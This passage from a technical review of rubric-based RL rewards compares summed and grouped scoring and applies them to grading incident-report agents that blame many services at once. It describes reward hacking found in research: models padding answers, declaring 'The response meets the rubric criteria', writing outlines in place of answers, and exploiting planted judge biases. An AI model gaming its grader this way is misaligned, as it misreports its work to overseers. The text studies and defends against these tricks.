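The next table gives the 4B results, averaged over three training runs for every reward.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Summed, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Summed, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
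| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |

ProRubric scored higher than the summed criteria on both measures, with an appropriateness of 45.8 against 29.5 for the 8B model. Both models still scored well below where they started after ProRubric training. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that meet few of the detailed requirements. Judges without a rubric disagreed about whether the untrained 4B model was better than the ProRubric one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%.

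Part of the remaining loss comes from padding, which ProRubric still rewards. In a small comparison of 35 medical answers, appending correct but unrequested material raised the summed reward by 41 points and ProRubric's by 49. The precision reward in *Eat Your Precision* discourages padding more directly, because every unnecessary sentence lowers it. A version of that reward raised the share of absence-based criteria met from 40.4% to 42.9%, whereas rewarding coverage alone lowered it to 37.2%. That experiment used a different base model and different judges, so it doesn't show which reward is better.

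### Explanations that failed

There is strong evidence that length alone doesn't explain the difference in appropriateness between the two rewards. Halving the response limit shortened the trained model's answers by 42% but raised appropriateness by only about a point. The shortened answers were much shorter than ProRubric's and still scored almost ten points lower. The evidence is weaker for the drop from the untrained model, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

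Changing the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, and turned the criteria that asked for needless tests into small penalties, but appropriateness stayed about the same. An incident team that only doubled the points for naming the true cause might also see little improvement, since a shotgun report would earn those points too.

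The training data did not cause the harm either. A model trained to imitate RubricHub's example answers, each the highest-scoring of six by rubric, reached an appropriateness of 66.3, above the untrained model. Training a policy to maximise the rubric's sum therefore did a lot of harm, even though using a rubric to choose the best of a few ordinary answers did none that was apparent. Penalising that policy for moving away from its starting point restored appropriateness to 49.3, but only when the penalty was strong enough to stop most of the learning.

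The judge is harder to rule out as a cause of the fall. GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro (a rank correlation of 0.84), so the fall doesn't depend on which judge graded the finished models. But every run used the same judge for its training reward. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed the summed model on one of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the training judge's family passed it roughly 45% of the time, up from 27.5% for the untrained model. A stricter training judge might have prevented some of the damage.

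All the alternatives to summing the criteria did better than the sum, and by similar amounts. Giving the whole checklist one overall score worked about as well as ProRubric, and so did giving each group partial credit. The evidence therefore supports no longer scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores, but it doesn't show that an all-or-nothing rule is the best replacement, and the researchers don't claim that it is.

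Failure clauses, the part of ProRubric most relevant to shotgun diagnoses, have the weakest support from the training results. Removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs, but the researchers removed only sentences with explicit failure wording. The edit test is more encouraging, since adding a needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points under ProRubric, compared with 1.4 when the researchers grouped the original criteria without clauses.

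### Where summing did less harm

The researchers also trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing. They scored 200 answers in each field on the same four general criteria, such as whether the answer deals with the main request first and whether it avoids repetition. The table shows how much appropriateness changed from the untrained model's score, and how much credit the summed reward gave for naming an item without analysing it.

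| Field | Change with summed criteria | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 |

The medical criteria gave the most credit for unexplained names, and medicine had the largest fall. A science criterion might require the derivation of a threshold energy, which a name alone can't satisfy, so the science model had to add real content to score higher. It still lost appropriateness because it added too much. Regrouping the science criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so in that field the wording of the criteria mattered as well as how their scores were combined. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

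An incident rubric mixes both kinds of criteria. The criteria that a name alone can satisfy carry the same risk as the medical ones, and they usually matter most.

Grouping criteria can work less well when an answer needs breadth. On ResearchQA, a test of broad research questions, ProRubric scored slightly lower than summing the criteria (61.1 against 62.9 for the 4B model) because it sometimes left out minor cases. A postmortem's list of follow-up work could omit minor items in the same way, so grouping may suit the diagnosis better than the recommendations.

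### The case against all-or-nothing groups

An all-or-nothing rule increases the effect of each mistake the judge makes. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of satisfied criteria, independently of each other, a perfect answer to a group of five fails 23% of the time. ProRubric's judge gives one verdict per group, so errors don't accumulate across criteria in this way, but a single wrong rejection still loses all the credit for the group.

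In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with a related rule and got worse results than with a sum. They recorded which criteria depend on others. For example, credit for using evidence should require the facts to be right. Their hard rule removed all credit from a criterion if its prerequisite failed. Their soft rule kept 60% of the credit when the link was weak and 20% when it was strong. On 500 HealthBench cases, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 54.6 with the hard rule, 56.7 with a plain sum and 62.9 with the soft rule. Lv and colleagues think the hard rule discards deserved credit when the judge's assessment is uncertain.

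Their result is a good reason to test a softer rule before adopting a strict one. It doesn't contradict ProRubric's result, because the rules differ and HealthBench's own rubric scores are closer to coverage than to appropriateness.

The way criteria are combined may matter in training even when it makes little difference on existing answers. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the criteria fixed and compared ways of combining them when a judge had to pick the better of two answers. A flat weighted sum picked correctly about 73% of the time with either of two judges, and adding up the scores through a hierarchy changed that by less than two percentage points. But no model had written the answers to exploit the sum, and the paper didn't test a rule that required all criteria to hold. An incident team that compared scoring rules on its agent's current reports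 could see similarly small differences and discover larger ones only after training.

Medical students have adapted to checklists in much the same way. In a common clinical exam, students interview actors who play patients while an examiner ticks off what they do. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023) reviews the research on these exams. (Mahmoud here is a physician in Riyadh, not the Scale AI researcher.) In one study, experienced physicians scored lower than trainees on checklists but higher when examiners rated broad qualities such as competence. In another, students who expected a checklist asked more closed questions, did better on the checklist and did worse on the broad ratings.

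Yet among 71 students at Mahmoud's own hospital, all of whom expected a checklist, the two methods gave very similar rankings (correlation 0.86). Similar rankings are therefore weak evidence of how people would behave if the scoring method changed.

### A grouped rubric for the failed checkout

The rubric below applies ProRubric's method to the incident where one of the shop's services has the wrong port. The points are invented and add up to 10.

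| Group | Criteria | Failure clause: no credit if the report… |
|---|---|---|
| Cause (6 points) | Names the service where the fault began (3), identifies the wrong port (2), gives the port number (1) | blames a healthy service |
| Spread (2 points) | Explains how the fault reached checkout (1), names checkout as affected (1) | relies on a connection that doesn't exist |
| Response (2 points) | Describes what customers experienced (1), recommends correcting the faulty service's port (1) | recommends a risky change to a healthy service |

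If payment is the cause, the focused report earns all 10 points. The shotgun report also names cart, shipping and currency as causes, so it earns no points for the cause group and scores 4, assuming everything else in it is right. It would score 8 in a summed version that deducts 2 points for naming healthy services, the largest deduction Gunjal and colleagues' template allows for a pitfall.

The agent doesn't know the cause in advance, so expected scores matter more. The next table uses the same probabilities as before (payment 40%, cart 25%, shipping 15%, currency 10%, others 10%). In the summed version, a report that misses the true cause can still earn 5 points, before the deduction, for the port, its number, the effect on checkout and the effect on customers. In the grouped version it earns nothing, because every group is incomplete. The last column applies a veto like *CARE*'s to the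 grouped rubric, so blaming a healthy service voids the whole report.

| Report | Summed, with deduction | Grouped | Grouped, with veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment only | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Payment, cart, shipping and currency | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Every service in the shop | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |

Grouping removes the shotgun report's lead, but a report that blames every service still ties with the focused one. As with a single deduction, naming more services after the first false one adds no further penalty, and here it might still earn the points for spread and response. A report that blames payment and cart has an expected score of 0.26, and the score then rises with each added service.

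Giving the cause group more weight would fix this. If the most likely suspect has probability p, the cause group needs more than 1 − p of the total weight for the focused report to beat a complete list. Here that means more than 60%. At 70%, the focused report would still score 0.40, the shotgun report 0.27 and the complete list 0.30. If the most likely suspect had only a 20% chance, the cause group would need more than 80% of the weight.

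The veto works at any weight but punishes small mistakes heavily. A report that explains payment's fault perfectly but wrongly adds that cart contributed would score 0, compared with 0.40 under grouping alone. A compromise, based on Lv and colleagues' soft rule, would be to cut the credit from the other groups to 60% when a report loses the cause group. That report would then score 0.24 when payment was the cause. The shotgun report's expected score would be 0.22 and the complete list's 0.24, both well below the focused report's 0.40. Any of these rules would be stricter than SREGym's pass mark, which a report can reach even if it blames healthy services.

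Graders should penalize omissions less than false blame. Under the current rubric, a correct diagnosis that leaves out the port number loses all 6 points for the cause. Partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing credit in the clinical experiment, so graders could deduct a little from the cause group for a missing detail and give zero only for blaming a healthy service.

The clause must also define what counts as blame. If it penalizes "probably payment, possibly cart", the agent will learn to hide its doubts. If it ignores anything labelled a possibility, the agent can list all four services that way and get the 3 points for naming the faulty service whenever one of them is right. To allow honest alternatives without rewarding them, the rubric should award those points only for the service the report names as its leading cause.

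## Keywords and claims of compliance written for the judge

A grouped rubric works only if the judge can tell a diagnosis from text that merely resembles one. An answer can also earn credit by repeating terms the judge expects or by claiming to have done what the rubric asks.

### Shared words and a repeated symptom

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collects 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. A language model reads an incident's title and a summary of what went wrong, then predicts the root cause in prose without investigating anything. Four formulas compare its prediction with the cause the company published. Three mainly measure shared words. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. The fourth, BERTScore, compares numerical representations of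 the words, so different words with similar meanings also count.

A wrong cause can score well on these formulas. In July 2022, customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace could not attach files to support cases. Google traced the problem to a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. A model instead predicted a failure in file uploads, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database".

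Tran and colleagues point out that descriptions of causes often take the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. The model can copy A from the summary. Here it repeated A and got B wrong, but its prediction still shared terms such as "file upload" and "users" with the published cause. Its version of B is also a hedged root cause because it covers three kinds of component in one phrase.

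A hand calculation shows that B can matter very little. Suppose the published cause of the failed checkout is "checkout failed for customers due to a wrong port in payment". With precision and recall weighted equally, ROUGE-L is twice the length of the shared sequence divided by the combined length of the two texts.

| Prediction | Shared sequence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout failed for customers due to a memory shortage in cart | 8 words | 0.73 |
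| Payment had the wrong port | 2 words | 0.25 |
| Checkout failed for customers due to a wrong port in payment, cart, shipping or currency | 11 words | 0.85 |

The memory-shortage prediction is wrong about both the service and the fault, yet it scores almost three times as high as the short correct one. The formula does discourage long lists. An agent that knows the fault is a wrong port and uses the published phrasing has an expected score of 0.95 if it names only payment and 0.84 if it names all four services. But blaming the wrong service lowers the score by only 0.09, so an agent trained on this score would learn to restate the symptom in the usual phrasing and would have little reason to find out which service failed.

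Tran and colleagues also manually checked 375 causes predicted by three of the better models. Only 26.4% were correct, and just seven matched the published cause precisely.

A language-model judge can ignore the symptom and compare only the causes, so the file-upload prediction should get no credit. Tran and colleagues decided against using one because models tend to favor their own output, lack specialist knowledge and score inconsistently. These objections are fair, but their example shows that the alternative is worse at recognizing a cause. A judge can still give too much credit. It might accept "backend service" as a description of a load balancer, which is the kind of error with related concepts that Mahmoud and colleagues found. It might also give credit for naming an item without analyzing it, as in the clinical consultation experiment.

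### Answers that certify themselves

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found that a model learned to tell the judge it had done the work. They compared two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning on science questions. In both, a larger teacher model can see the rubric. With imitation, the small model copies complete answers that the teacher wrote to score as highly as possible. With on-policy distillation, it writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word.

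Reinforcement learning after imitation produced a model that increasingly praised its own answers. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the model described the derivation it had supposedly given, claimed to have written at least 7,000 words and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks, while the model prepared by distillation wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.65.

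By step 600, a keyword search flagged claims of this kind in 75.2% of the imitation-trained model's answers, compared with 1.7% of the other model's. Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, telling it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. The imitation-trained model's average score over all answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42. It fell further, to 0.40, when they removed credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. The other model's score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889.

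Nearly all of the drop came from the regrading itself, so the judge could recognize most of the empty claims once it was instructed to look for them. The experiment introduced the new instructions and the demand for quotations together, so it can't show which mattered more.

The habit may have started with the teacher. Its instructions said to maximize the score without mentioning the rubric, but Wang and colleagues suspect that some of its answers still contained claims of compliance, which the small model copied and reinforcement learning then strengthened. In another run, they asked the teacher for a complete answer and left out the instruction to maximize the score. The small model learned a different trick, which was to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it listed things an answer should provide or discuss, without supplying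 them, and scored 30 out of 30. By step 896, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.68 to 0.36.

An incident agent could do the same with SREGym's checklist. It could claim credit for two of the nine questions without naming a service by writing "This report identifies the origin of the failure and separates it from its effects." It could also write "Identify the service whose port is wrong," which outlines a diagnosis without giving one. Both sentences would be easy to reuse for every incident.

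### What a quotation can establish

For their final tests, Wang and colleagues used a stricter version of the quotation rule with a different judge, GPT-4o-mini. When a particular line supports a verdict, the judge must quote the words exactly and give the line number, and a program checks the match. The instructions also warn against keyword stuffing (keyword padding), so they would suit incident rubrics too.

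A quotation shows that an answer contains a statement, but not that the statement is true. A judge can quote "payment has a wrong port" as easily from a shotgun report as from a focused one. To catch the shotgun report, the judge would have to quote every sentence that blames a service and compare each with the ground truth. Wang and colleagues also applied the quotation rule only after training. A model trained against the rule might learn to write sentences that are easy to quote, so the results don't show how well the rule would work as part of a reward.

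### When every answer has full marks

At step 600, all eight answers received full rubric credit in 41.2% of the imitation-trained model's prompt groups. Group relative policy optimization gets no training signal from equal scores within a group, so only other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, can still affect training on these groups.

Suppose two of eight incident reports explain the fault in payment and the other six only claim to. If all eight score 1, the rubric is saturated. The high average looks like success, but training can't favor the two good reports or discourage the six empty ones. If a stricter judge gave the empty reports 0.4, the average would fall to 0.55, and training would make the good reports more likely and the empty ones less likely.

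Shotgun diagnoses could saturate a rubric that doesn't penalize false causes. If every report in a group lists every service and describes the fault correctly, a focused report with the right answer would only tie with them. Partial credit helps when all the answers score zero because none meets every criterion in a group, but it can't separate answers that all get full marks, so the rubric needs a criterion that some of them fail.

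### Planting a bias in the judge

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to tell when a model starts exploiting its judge, because nobody has a separate measure of quality at every step. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by planting the weakness themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses one judge to score an answer against the rubric and a second to look for a chosen feature:

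reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The rubric score alone serves as the clean score. A model still assigns it, but in a small check it differed from human scores by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health advice, with one planted bias per run. The table shows the training step at which exploitation began, which is when the gap between the reward and the clean score had grown and the feature favored by the bias had become common among high-scoring answers.

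| Planted bias | What earns the bonus | Instruction following | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Particular words or phrases | 116 | 91 |
| Tone | Blessings and warm closing phrases | not exploited | 68 |
| Format | A rigid three-part structure | 301 | not exploited |
| Self-praise | Praise for the answer itself | 478 | 460 |

The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. To explain the differences in timing, Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, comparing the odds of finding the feature in good answers with the odds in poor ones. The ratio was between 0.9 and 1.1 for the lexical and tone biases, which the model exploited early, and below 0.6 for self-praise, which it took longest to exploit. Training that reinforces good answers also reinforces the features that already accompany them. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule,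 and the pattern did not hold when the researchers changed the size of the bonus in two of the settings. With a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0, the format bias in instruction following had a higher ratio than the lexical bias in health advice, yet the model exploited it later.

Once exploitation began, the feature spread quickly in every run except the one with the format bias. When asked for that format, Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

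If both patterns hold for incident reports, a model could discover shotgun diagnoses early. Longer lists are more likely to include the true cause, so length would correlate with credit from the start, and listing four services is easy. This is an inference from CHERRL, which did not plant a preference for lists.

The exploitation lowered the model's performance. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias, but 36.1 after learning self-praise. A general test can miss such a decline. After the self-praise run on instruction following, the model's score on a test of that skill fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while its score on Arena-Hard, a broader benchmark, stayed about the same.

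### Finding the start of exploitation

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find the onset from training logs. The agent is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed, measures how common the change is, and narrows down when it began.

The best version detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the onset differed from the reference by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where the change was so gradual that the researchers' own estimates ranged from step 301 to step 443. General coding agents given the same logs also raised an alarm in every run, but their average errors ranged from 33 to 70 steps. Two simpler monitors, which checked three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed the exploitation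 in all three health-advice runs, and giving one of them the scores didn't help.

These are good results for a method that cost about five cents per run. But the comparison covers only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Its explanations were also less reliable than its timing. In the tone run, for example, it reported padding with comments about the answer. A team that wanted to repair the reward would still have to work out what the model was exploiting.

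Shotgun diagnoses should be easier to monitor because the team knows what to look for. A program or a judge could count the causes in each report, and the team could plot the average over training. If the average rises while the share of reports with a correct leading cause stays flat, the model is probably gaining credit from longer lists.

### Hiding some of the criteria

Yang and colleagues' Rubric Dropout is meant to make wording tricks less reliable by hiding a random share of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, which keeps the comparison fair. A stock phrase that satisfies just one criterion earns credit only at the steps that include that criterion.

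For the eight-billion-parameter model, hiding half the criteria raised the stronger judge's scores. It also reduced false credit, the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected, from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria gave slightly lower scores than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

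Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria require a clear structure and each is hidden independently with a 50% chance, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. In the reported comparisons, it raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

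Most of these figures come from single runs and may be unreliable, because results varied in the one setting that was repeated. Yang and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria hidden, and it scored 26.2 and 23.1. The model trained without dropout scored 23.2, so one of the two runs showed no gain. The eight-billion-parameter model's seven-point gain in science is more convincing, but its score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it.

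Nobody appears to have tested Rubric Dropout on shotgun diagnoses, but it would probably help little. Suppose a rubric gives credit for naming the faulty service, the wrong port and the effect on customers. A report that blames all four services for a wrong port meets all three criteria whenever one of those services is at fault. It therefore gets full marks on any subset of the criteria, and a correct report that blames only the faulty service can at best tie with it.

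Yang and colleagues' analysis also supports this. Dropout adds more noise when an answer's advantage depends on fewer criteria. A report that covers every component can gain on many criteria, so dropout would add about as little noise to its reward as to a thorough answer's. If listing every component helps only with the criterion for the faulty service, dropout makes that reward noisier, but it does the same to the reward for finding the right service through investigation.

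Dropout could even remove protection a rubric already has. If one criterion penalizes blaming healthy services, hiding half the criteria removes that penalty at about half the steps, where the shotgun report regains its advantage. Yang and colleagues mention but did not test a version that never hides certain criteria. An incident rubric should exempt its penalties from dropout.

### Attacking the rubric before training

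Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, change the rubric itself. They first have a language model write a rubric from the question, then attack and repair it in up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes what is wrong with it.
2. The rubric's judge checks that the answer gets full marks.
3. A separate quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the fault is real and serious.
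4. A repair agent revises the rubric to catch this fault and similar ones.
5. The rubric's judge grades the answer again. The system accepts the revision only if the answer now fails a criterion and a reviewer approves the change.

In one of their examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, an error that resembles a false cause in a list. The original rubric checks only the capital's name, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the additional claim.

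The researchers tested the rubrics by measuring how often the better of two answers got the higher score. Across nine test sets, accuracy averaged 70.1% for the original rubrics, 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing actual bad answers. The repaired rubrics had hardly more criteria than the originals, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria.

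The repaired rubrics also worked well in training. Three small models trained with them on 2,000 ordinary user questions got the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The advantage remained after controlling for answer length, which suggests the models were not simply writing more. But Yang and colleagues did not track exploitation during training and call this evidence indirect. Their main setup also uses one model as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a fault it can't recognize could survive every round. Dai and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since their model usually found a new exploit after the first repair.

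RubricArmor looks more promising than dropout against shotgun diagnoses, though this too is an untested inference. An attacker could write a report that blames payment, cart, shipping and currency for the wrong port. A rubric without penalties would give the report full marks, which would expose the missing penalty. But recognizing that three of the services were healthy would require the ground truth, and RubricArmor gives the quality judge only the task and the answer. The list might therefore look like sensible caution.

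The repair would also have to cover every healthy service. If a criterion only forbade blaming cart, the attacker could blame another healthy service, whereas "blames no service except payment" rules them all out. Even this criterion might not be enough, because RubricArmor gives every criterion equal weight and accepts a repair if it lowers the bad answer's score at all. The table applies this to the failed checkout, using the usual probabilities and assuming that every report gets the port and the effect on customers right.

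| Rubric | Focused report, expected score | Shotgun report, expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Service, port and effect on customers | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| With "blames no healthy service" added | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| With the added criterion counted twice | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The added criterion passes RubricArmor's test because the shotgun report no longer gets full marks, but that report still has the higher expected score. The focused report's expected score is higher only when the new criterion has more than 1.25 times the weight of the criterion for naming the service. A better acceptance test for incident rubrics would therefore compare the two kinds of report over many incidents, including some where the focused report names the wrong service, and accept the repair only if the focused reports score higher on average.
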